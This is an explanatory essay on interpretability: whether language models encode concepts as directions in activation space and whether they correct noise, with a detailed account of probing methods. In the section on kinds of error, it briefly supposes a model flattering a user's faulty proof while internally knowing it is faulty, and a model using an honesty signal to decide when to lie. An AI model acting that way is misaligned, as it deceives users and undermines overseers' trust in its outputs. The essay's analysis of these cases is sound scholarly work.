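# Do neural networks encode concepts and correct errors in them?

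## Activations, features and three kinds of error

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of such models, often say that a network "encodes" a concept, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some also say that the network "error-corrects" the concept, meaning that it restores the concept's internal signal when something disturbs it. Researchers dispute both claims, partly because they use "encode" and "error" in several senses.

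### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the numbers that stay the same from one use to the next. They start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the network's predictions. According to *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an introductory essay, the weights hold most of what a model "knows". Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with the input. From here on, "an activation" means the whole list of numbers, or vector, that the network computes at some layer for a given input.

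The difference between weights and activations matters for any claim about encoding. A model may have weights that lead it to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Those weights stay the same while it processes a bread recipe, but its activations may then have nothing to do with France. "The model encodes the capital of France" can therefore describe a lasting disposition or a passing state, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. The same distinction applies to errors, since a disturbance to an activation is confined to one run, whereas a change to the weights carries over into every later run.

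Most language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a part called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector at each position as a "residual stream". It is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that the layers so far have added:

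x after n layers = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer n

Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. A last step turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

Because layers only add to the stream, information that one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The stream probably needs this clearing because many more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one.

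The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space together with the weights that interact with it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no particular reason for the 17th number in the vector to mean anything by itself, and researchers looking for concepts in the stream mostly look for directions.

### Concepts as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to track internally, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The simplest way a network might do this is to use one neuron per feature, and early studies found some neurons that fit, including a "Canada" neuron in a small language model. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The older alternative is that neurons store information collectively, so researchers should study the vector of their activations. *Geometry of Distributed Representations*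 (Bau, 2024) traces this view to the connectionist psychologists of the 1980s.

The linear representation hypothesis is the most widely used proposal about how the vector is organised. In its plainest form it holds that an activation is a sum of concept vectors, one for each concept present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example with only two dimensions. If the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then the activation for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. A common variant multiplies each vector by a weight, which might stand for how strongly the concept is present:

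h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the activation, each w is a feature direction, and each f is the value of that feature on the current input.

One way to get a concept back out of the sum is to measure how far the activation points along the *dogs* vector, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product). This gives 4.09 for *dogs* alone and 0.66 for *jump* alone. The reading for *jump* is not zero because the two vectors are not at right angles, so an input with *jump* but no dogs would still produce a faint reading of *dogs*. This false signal along one feature's direction, caused by another feature, is called interference. It can be avoided here by taking the dot product with [0.476, −0.159] instead, which is at right angles to *jump*. This gives 1 for *dogs*, 0 for *jump* and 1 for the two together. The direction that best reads a feature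 out of an activation can therefore differ from the direction that puts it in. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same point with overlapping vectors for "cat" and "happy".

A plain sum ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. McCoy and colleagues think networks are unlikely to solve this by learning separate vectors for *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object*, because they would need one for every pairing of word and position. They propose that networks instead combine a vector for the word with a vector for its role, and report that an equation of this form can replace the representations of several language models with little change in the models' behaviour.

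Not every feature seems to be a straight line. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version can't be refuted, but only because a defender can reply to any counterexample that the feature was not one of the "some". Results also depend on the test data. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a specified model, place in the model, feature and set of inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis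 Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust the claim that "networks represent concepts linearly" when it comes without those details.

### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and steering

The corrected reading of *dogs* worked because there were two concepts in two dimensions. If a third concept vector is added to the same plane along a different line, the correction fails, because no direction in a plane is at right angles to two different lines. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features at angles of 120 degrees. When one of them is active with value 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. If features are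 never negative, setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer exactly. When all three are equally active, however, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active. Superposition is useful if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because such cancellations are then rare.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features, even though the features' directions don't overlap. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt therefore requires that the directions overlap and that some single procedure can still recover the features to a stated accuracy.

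Nobody knows a trained model's feature directions beforehand, but researchers can estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Its training rewards it for rebuilding the activation accurately and for using few directions at a time. Researchers then label a direction by looking at which inputs make it active. One such list for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 34 million directions, of which about 12 million are ever active. The researcher chooses the length of the list, so these figures are not a count of the model's features. SAEs have also had mixed results, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points to growing evidence that they often do worse than simple linear methods.

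Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to push its output towards a concept. With direction v and strength a, the activation h becomes h + av, and the later layers use this new value. The best-known case used an entry from an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased its activation, the model's text repeatedly mentioned the bridge.

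### What it takes to correct an error

The word "error-correcting" comes from engineering, where it has an exact meaning. Suppose that a sender transmits bits, each a 0 or a 1, over a line that flips each bit with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A single bit arrives wrong one time in ten. In the three-copy repetition code the sender transmits 000 for 0 and 111 for 1, and the receiver takes a majority vote. The vote fails only if two or three of the copies flip:

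3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, at the price of sending three times as many bits.

Eight strings can arrive, but only 000 and 111 are valid. A receiver who gets 010 therefore knows that something went wrong and corrects it to the nearest valid string, 000. Without a list of valid strings, the receiver couldn't recognize 010 as an error or know what to change it to. The code also needs the six invalid strings, because they separate the two valid ones.

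The code has two further properties that matter for neural networks. If two copies flip, a 1 sent as 111 can arrive as 001, and the receiver will change it to 000 with no sign that anything is wrong. And if the sender mistakenly transmits 0 when the truth is 1, the code protects that 0 just as well as it would have protected a correct 1.

Unlike an engineered code, a neural network has no specification that defines its valid states. A researcher who claims that a network corrects errors therefore has to say which internal states count as valid and show that the network moves disturbed states back towards them. A natural hypothesis, which needs its own evidence, is that each feature has a few normal values, such as clearly absent and clearly present, and that later layers remove small deviations from these values.

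### Noise, falsehood and unwanted behaviour

"Error" can mean a disturbance of an internal signal. Suppose the *dogs* feature would have had the value 1, but interference or a researcher's intervention makes it 0.9. The correct value is the one the signal would have had without the disturbance, whether or not that value matches the outside world. If later layers bring the signal back towards 1 within the same run, that is noise correction, the only sense in which a network resembles the receiver of a repetition code.

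Another kind of error is misrepresentation, in which an internal state is false of the world. One much-studied small model learned from move records of the board game Othello, and Lee and colleagues list it among the cases in which researchers recovered the state of the board from the residual stream. Suppose that on some input its activations represent a black disc on a square where the game has a white one. This error can occur even when the signal is clean, and only information about the board, such as the earlier moves, could correct it. A contributor to *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an online discussion, is concerned with this kind of error when arguing that an advanced AI would need loops of detection and correction to stop its internal model from drifting away from outside processes.

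Finally, in discussions of AI safety, an "error" is often a departure from what the designers wanted. Suppose a model praises a user's faulty proof while its activations correctly represent the proof as faulty. There is no noise in its signals and its internal state is accurate, but its output is still an error in this sense because its designers wanted honest feedback. Remmelt, a critic of interpretability as a safety method, uses "error" this way in a list of reasons why inspecting a model's internals will not keep it safe. One reason is that errors become harder to define at higher levels of abstraction. This counts against the hope of detecting and repairing misbehaviour in general, but much less against the claim that a network cleans up noise in a signal, because error can then be defined as a difference from the undisturbed run.

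Confusing these senses leads to bad inferences. Someone who hears that "the model error-corrects its concept of honesty" might conclude that the model will stay honest. In the noise sense, the claim means only that the internal signal for honesty resists small disturbances, which would be just as true if the model used the signal to decide when to lie. Correcting one kind of error can even hinder correcting another. If designers steer a model towards better behaviour, the steering is itself a disturbance, and a network that was good at removing disturbances might undo some of it.

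### The claims in dispute

The dispute is about three claims, which can be true or false separately:

- Neural networks encode concepts. On the affirmative side, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the structures found inside language models may amount to a form of understanding. Much depends on what "encode" requires beyond the fact that an outside observer can recover the concept.
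- Neural networks correct errors in the concepts they encode. This is a question about noise first of all, and an answer to it does not settle whether networks also correct false states or unwanted behaviour.
- Knowing these things helps people predict what a model will do. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on AI safety, doubts it, on the ground that the surest way to learn how a complex system behaves in an environment is to run it there. Critics replied that researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, and that a coarse forecast, for instance whether a model is deceptive, may need far less than a full simulation.

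## What "encode" can mean

Consider the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". A model that has learned English should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave", because the subject, "man", is singular. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this example with BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. Suppose BERT gets it right, and someone explains this by saying that it encodes the subject's number, meaning whether the subject is singular or plural. The explanation could mean any of the following, roughly from weakest to strongest:

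- BERT's activations carry information about the number, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work it out from them.
- An observer of limited power, such as a simple classifier, can work it out from them.
- BERT's later layers use the number, so changing its signal changes the verb.
- The signal has a content that can be false, so BERT can be mistaken about the number and not merely lack a signal for it.

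### Information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Let T be the subject's number. If half of all sentences have singular subjects, someone who has seen nothing faces one bit of uncertainty about T, as with a coin toss. This is the entropy of T, written H(T). The uncertainty that remains on average after they see the activation R is H(T | R), and the mutual information is the difference:

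I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

If the activation determines the number, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every activation leaves one answer 90% likely and the other 10%, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

This looks like a natural measure of how much a layer encodes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that it is what researchers estimate when they train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. But they also showed how little it can reveal about a network. A layer's activations are a function of the input sentence S. Anyone who has the sentence can compute the activations, and can therefore guess the number at least as well as someone who has only the activations. So

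I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

By the data-processing inequality, computation can lose information but can't add any, so no layer holds more information about the subject's number than the raw text does.

Under a mild assumption, it doesn't hold less either. Activations are long lists of real numbers, and two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same list. If they never do, an observer with unlimited computing power could work back from the activations to the sentence, so the two quantities are equal. (Pimentel and colleagues set aside the rounding of numbers in real computers.)

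In this sense, BERT encodes the subject's number just as well as the text does. It also encodes how many letters the sentence has, and everything else that the text determines. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights, as long as it also gives different sentences different activations. The claim is nearly trivial for an ordinary layer, though it can fail for a stage that throws information away, such as the model's final choice of a single word.

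Measurements can seem to contradict the theory. Pimentel and colleagues trained large probes to predict parts of speech from BERT's vectors and from fastText's, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information as fastText's, but in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by up to 4.2% of the total uncertainty about parts of speech. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the best possible probe from limited data, and urged researchers to study how easily information can be extracted.

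### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a measure of this kind. In one of its examples, someone intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to someone who can't break the code.

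Their measure therefore starts from a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear classifiers. A predictor assigns a probability to each answer, and its surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true one. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can reach when it sees R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without seeing R. The usable information is again a difference:

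I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

A toy case shows how a layer might do this. Suppose an activation has two entries, each +1 or −1, that all four combinations are equally common, and that the subject is plural exactly when the signs differ. The two entries together determine whether the subject is singular or plural, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear classifier can only use a weighted sum of the entries, and no choice of weights gives a lower average surprise than always answering fifty-fifty, so the usable information for linear classifiers is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two entries, the product is −1 for plural and +1 for singular. A linear classifier can now extract the full bit, even though the mutual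 information is still 1 bit.

This is much closer to what people usually mean when they say a deep layer encodes something. The text of the example sentence contains the subject's number, but a simple reader that uses only the word before the gap, "children", wrongly predicts a plural. If BERT's layers have moved the number of "man" to the position of the gap, a simple reader there can correctly predict a singular.

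Under this definition, whether a network encodes a property depends on the reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative" and gives a language model as an example of an observer. An outside classifier may be better or worse at extracting a property than the network's later layers, so its success does not show what those layers can extract. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a feature as a pattern that some layer encodes, and treats how later computations read it as a separate question.

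### Who reads the code?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette has objected to the whole idea of a neural code on similar grounds. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) drew 27 published commentaries, which he answered in *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019). One exchange concerned the spiking cells of the heart, which fire faster as a person runs faster, so an observer could estimate a runner's speed from their firing rate. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, denied that this makes the firing rate a code for speed, but Brette replied that their own definition of a code did not explain why. Brette argues that when neuroscientists call such a correlation a code, they are describing what they themselves can decode, whereas a real code also needs a reader who knows what the symbols stand for. If that reader is some part of the brain, someone has to explain how that part knows, which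 risks an infinite regress.

Another group of commentators, de Wit and colleagues, replied that scientists should ask what the brain could decode from its own activity. Brette answered that decoding is still a metaphor, because a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, and the brain doesn't turn its activity back into a stimulus.

A better reply for neural networks is that later layers can depend on a signal without decoding it. BERT's later layers need only raise the score of "waves" when the signal has one value and the score of "wave" when it has another, without recovering the message "singular". That takes no understanding, so the regress doesn't start. Some of Brette's reasons also apply less to a language model than to an animal. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), Santoro and colleagues argued that the coding metaphor is an insufficient guide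 for building AI that learns to reach goals in a changing environment. As Brette reports their point, an agent's actions affect what it meets next, so there is no fixed set of stimuli to encode. But in a single run of BERT, the input is a fixed string and the computation goes one way. Brette accepts talk of communication in somewhat similar conditions, such as the path from the eye along the optic nerve.

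A researcher who can read a property from a network's activations still has not shown that the network uses it.

### Causal use

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a component of a model represents a property. The component is the pattern of activations at one place in the model across all the inputs of some task.

- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
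- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property on some input.

Harding takes these criteria from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and treats them as components of a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. Harding contributes a test for each one. The activations meet the Information criterion if a researcher can train a probe whose average error on new inputs falls below a chosen threshold.

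Researchers test for Use with an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation while the model runs. They remove the information about number, leave the rest of the activation alone, and check whether the output gets worse. If BERT was using that information, it should now give "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probabilities.

Both halves of that instruction are hard to follow. Nobody knows beforehand how the later layers use the number, so making it undetectable by one probe may leave intact what those layers rely on. Harding therefore requires the change to increase uncertainty in the predictions of the number from every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. If the later layers are linear, for instance, the stand-ins should be linear too. Which probes qualify in general is an open problem.

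Changing only the number is difficult because the same activation carries other properties, such as the fact that "with the children" belongs to "man". An intervention aimed at number might also scramble this grammatical structure. The probabilities of "waves" and "wave" would then move together because of the scrambled structure, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using the number. So Harding also requires probes for every other property to give nearly the same readings before and after the intervention. No experiment can check every property and every plausible probe, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree. In practice, researchers would train several probes for each property they care about and treat them as a sample.

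Even an imperfect test of this kind excludes much that the weaker senses include. For example, a probe might recover the number of letters in a sentence from BERT's activations, but if removing that information changes none of BERT's predictions, BERT doesn't encode it in the causal sense.

### Content that can be wrong

Suppose BERT prefers "wave" to "waves" after "The man with the children". A natural explanation is that it represented the singular subject as plural. This explanation goes beyond causal use because it implies that an internal state can represent something incorrectly.

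Philosophers explain such cases by separating a representation's vehicle, the thing inside the system that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* compares them to the lines on a map and the territory they depict. In BERT, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space, and the content might be that the subject is plural. According to the essay, interpretability researchers have used "feature" for both. An influential 2020 paper describes features as "connected by weights", which is only possible for things inside a network, but also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are parts of pictures. Whether a model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content, and answering it may require different methods from finding which layer or direction is involved.

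In these terms, noise disturbs the vehicle, whereas misrepresentation is a mismatch between the content and the world.

Harding's test for misrepresentation is another intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation so that all the plausible stand-in probes move closer to the true answer, again without disturbing other properties. If the output improves, the activation had misrepresented the property. In the example, the researcher would shift the signal towards "singular" and check whether "waves" gains probability. If it doesn't, the mistake is probably elsewhere, perhaps in a later step that handles a correct signal badly. Harding also describes a hypothetical case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the signal towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the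 sentence as grammatical.

This test can count a weak but correct signal as a misrepresentation. Suppose the probes correctly read the subject as singular with 70% confidence, and the intervention raises this to 99%. The output will probably improve, so the activation counts as having misrepresented the number. But a weak, correct signal is more like a noisy one than a false one. To distinguish weak signals from false ones, a researcher would also have to check which answer the probes favoured before the intervention.

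Explaining misrepresentation also requires explaining what gives a signal its content. In 2022 Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording reviewed how neuroscientists use the word "representation" and separated three aspects of it, each building on the one before. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, illustrates them with a mouse. The correlational aspect is that certain neurons fire whenever the mouse sees a predator. The causal aspect is that their firing makes the mouse run away. The teleological aspect is that the purpose of the firing is to help the mouse survive. Error is possible because the firing has a purpose. If the neurons fire at a harmless shadow and the mouse flees, the firing has still caused the running but has not served its purpose.

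The philosopher Nicholas Shea developed a detailed account of this kind in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). As Harding summarises it, a component represents a property if it carries correlational information that helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. On this account, one signal in BERT would represent the subject's number, because training favoured weights that led to the right verbs, and the signal's correlation with the subject's number explains how the model gets the verbs right. The signal would therefore be wrong when it takes its "plural" value on a sentence about one man.

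This works less well when a system's function is unclear. Developers train a language model on one objective and then tune it on others, and users prompt it to do tasks that no training may have stabilised. Harding deals with this by stipulating the task, as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, and asking what the activations represent relative to that task. This approach is workable, but it makes what the activations represent depend partly on the researcher's choice of task. For example, if the task is to continue an essay by a learner of English who often gets verbs wrong, "wave" may be the better answer.

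### When the mapping does all the work

All four senses involve a mapping between a network's states and the things it supposedly encodes, and a free choice of mapping can make almost any claim about encoding true. The philosopher John Searle argued that if people may freely choose which physical states of a wall correspond to which states of a program, then a large enough wall is running WordStar, an early word processor.

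d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, show that networks face the same problem. They study what it takes for a network to encode a knowledge base, which is a set of logical sentences. Suppose a network always settles into a single state. Someone can simply declare that this state stands for all the situations in which the knowledge base is true. Nothing in the declaration depends on which knowledge base it was, so the same network encodes every other one as well.

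They also point to a simple network that computes either OR or AND, depending on how one groups its states. For example, a device with three voltage levels could give a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise. If "low" counts as 0 and the other two levels count as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is OR. If "high" counts as 1 and the other two count as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND.

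For the subject's number, the equivalent trick is a lookup table that pairs the activation for each sentence in a sample with the right answer. It would work perfectly on that sample even for an untrained network, because the table would supply the grammatical information.

The usual reply is to restrict the mapping, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe several ways of doing so. One requires the states to carry information about the outside world. Another requires the parts of the system to affect each other as the parts of the computation do. They are most interested in a third, taken from Shea, which requires the computation to benefit the organism. Running WordStar, for example, would not help an animal deal with its surroundings. Similarly, they consider an encoding in a network more interesting if it is relevant to the network's ability to learn its data. They add that nobody has yet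 produced general conditions for telling a relevant mapping from an arbitrary one.

The objection therefore defeats an encoding claim that rests on a mapping chosen after the fact. It is much weaker against a claim about a simple reader fitted on some sentences and tested on others, because a lookup table would fail on new sentences. Causal tests also help answer the objection, unless the researcher may use any mapping at all.

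### Binding words to roles

A mapping can also be too restrictive. A plain sum of concept vectors is the same for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", so no decoder, however powerful, could tell from the sum who was chasing whom. Grammatical number has the same problem. If the activation for "The man with the children" is a sum that includes one vector for "singular" and one for "plural", the sum doesn't show which one belongs to the subject.

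*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tested tensor product representations, one way of combining word vectors with role vectors. This method binds a word to a role, such as subject or object, by multiplying every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector. This gives a grid of numbers for each word-role pair, and the method then adds up the grids.

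Suppose that *dogs* is [1, 2], *cats* is [3, 1], *subject* is [1, 0] and *object* is [0, 1]. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, and writing a semicolon between the rows of each grid:

dogs as subject + cats as object = [1 0; 2 0] + [0 3; 0 1] = [1 3; 2 1]

cats as subject + dogs as object = [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 2] = [3 1; 1 2]

The grids now differ. We can find the subject by multiplying the grid by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here that vector is [1, 0], which picks out the first column. That column is [1, 2] (*dogs*) in the first sentence and [3, 1] (*cats*) in the second. This works even if the role vectors aren't at right angles, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A last linear step turns the grid into a vector of the same length as the model's activations.

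Zhang and McCoy fitted this equation to activations from sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. It accounted for more than 60% of the variation in three language models, and more than 90% in three models that turn sentences into vectors for tasks such as search. They then tested whether the structure the equation describes affects a model's output. Given "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "linguist". Copying in an activation from a run on a sentence with a different subject can often change that answer. When Zhang and McCoy calculated the change from the equation instead, the effects across layers and positions were almost identical to those of copying, with a correlation of at least 0.9998.

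This is good evidence that activations contain something with the structure of a word bound to a role, at least for these sentences. But all the sentences followed one template, and the researchers supplied the roles by hand, so the results don't show that the models sort the words of ordinary text into subjects and objects. Also, because the sum of grids has one term for each pairing of a word and a role, a good match on the pairings used to fit the equation could equally come from a long list of unrelated vectors, one for each pairing. The better evidence against that is an exploratory experiment in which Zhang and McCoy left some pairings out of the fitting and found that the equation still worked for those pairings.

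### Does a network need our concepts?

Some critics think that talk of encoding adds nothing, even when researchers use it carefully. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that people already understand the mechanism of these networks because people designed it. In their view, people know what each unit computes and what function training is meant to approximate, but don't understand the data that the network has compressed. If this is right, it is hard to see what a claim like "the network represents the subject's number" could add.

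Saying that a network encodes a concept can describe many cases at once. For example, of two networks with the same design and training objective, one might make the verb agree with the subject and the other with the nearest noun. Both would get "The man waves" right, but only the first would get "The man with the children waves" right. This difference would be hard to see in a list of all the multiplications in each network, but we can state it in one sentence about subjects and number, and use that sentence to predict what each network will do with new inputs. The critics are right that such a description introduces no new causes. It is a claim about how the known causes are organised, so it can be false and needs testing.

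Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, defends talk of representation in a similar way, without saying what representation is. An engineer who thinks of voltages as representing 1s and 0s can use logic as a model of how a circuit's parts affect each other. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would work in reverse, from the circuit to the logic. Researchers have done this with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation, when they describe one of its parts in terms of the moon's uneven motion. The description is equally useful whether or not the device really represents the moon. Richmond offers this approach as an alternative to those of Shea and of Baker and colleagues, who start by asking what makes something a representation. Richmond's approach suits much of interpretability, where researchers mainly want a model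 of the network that works. It is less helpful for deciding whether a network is wrong about something or just organised differently from the description, because the description fits badly in both cases.

Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, disputes the common assumption that networks must develop human concepts to perform complex tasks. He accepts that they may learn some, but thinks they may also learn non-human ones. It can be hard to tell which kind a network has learned, as grammatical number shows. "I" is singular, yet English has "I wave" and not "I waves". To choose verbs, a model needs to know which subjects take the form with "-s", a slightly different category from the singular. A probe trained on sentences about men and children would score equally well whichever category the model tracked. Sentences with "I" would distinguish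 the two, but a researcher would know to include such sentences only after thinking of the alternative category.

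## Testing whether a concept can be read from activations

The usual way to test whether activations carry a property in readable form is to train a probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this for the truth of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Their procedure is typical:

1. Collect statements with known labels. One of their sets has 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true.
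2. Run the model on each statement and save the activation h at one layer. They used the position of the final full stop, because attention can bring information there from every earlier word.
3. Use 70% of the statements for training and keep the rest for testing.
4. Compute the average training activation μ, and look for a vector w that makes the following formula give high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements:

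p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If w is [2, −1] and h − μ is [1, 0.5], the dot product is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Training adjusts w in small steps to increase the average log-probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The final w is the candidate feature direction, here a "truth direction".

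Poulis and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe has the order backwards.

A probe has to be tested on statements it wasn't trained on. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, have 4,096 entries, but the probe was trained on only 1,116 statements. With more adjustable numbers than examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Even a high test score can mislead, because the network may have contributed little to it.

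### Control tasks

A probe that predicts parts of speech could learn to recognise each word and memorise its usual tag, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability with a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

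They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task, but was much better at memorising. On a harder task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, a probe of this kind did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

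Pimentel and colleagues objected that these control tasks are not much like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone. A prompting-based probe that seemed highly selective by other tests scored 74.48% on them. The objection is reasonable, because tags are easier to memorise when the word is easy to identify from the activation. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the second layer makes words harder to identify. Selectivity therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and a low value is a reason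 to doubt the evidence that the network encodes a property but does not prove that the network lacks it.

A control also has to account for any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Copying worked more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

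### Description length

*Pareto Probing* (2020) argued that researchers must judge a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because it is easy to score well on either one alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combined the two in a single number.

Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block at full price, which is log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, after which they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits if p is 0.99. If the first block has n₁ labels, the total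 is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the sum covers all the later labels y, each predicted from its activation h by a probe trained only on earlier blocks. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and the total is small. Random tags are expensive because the probe has to see each word before it can predict that word's tag.

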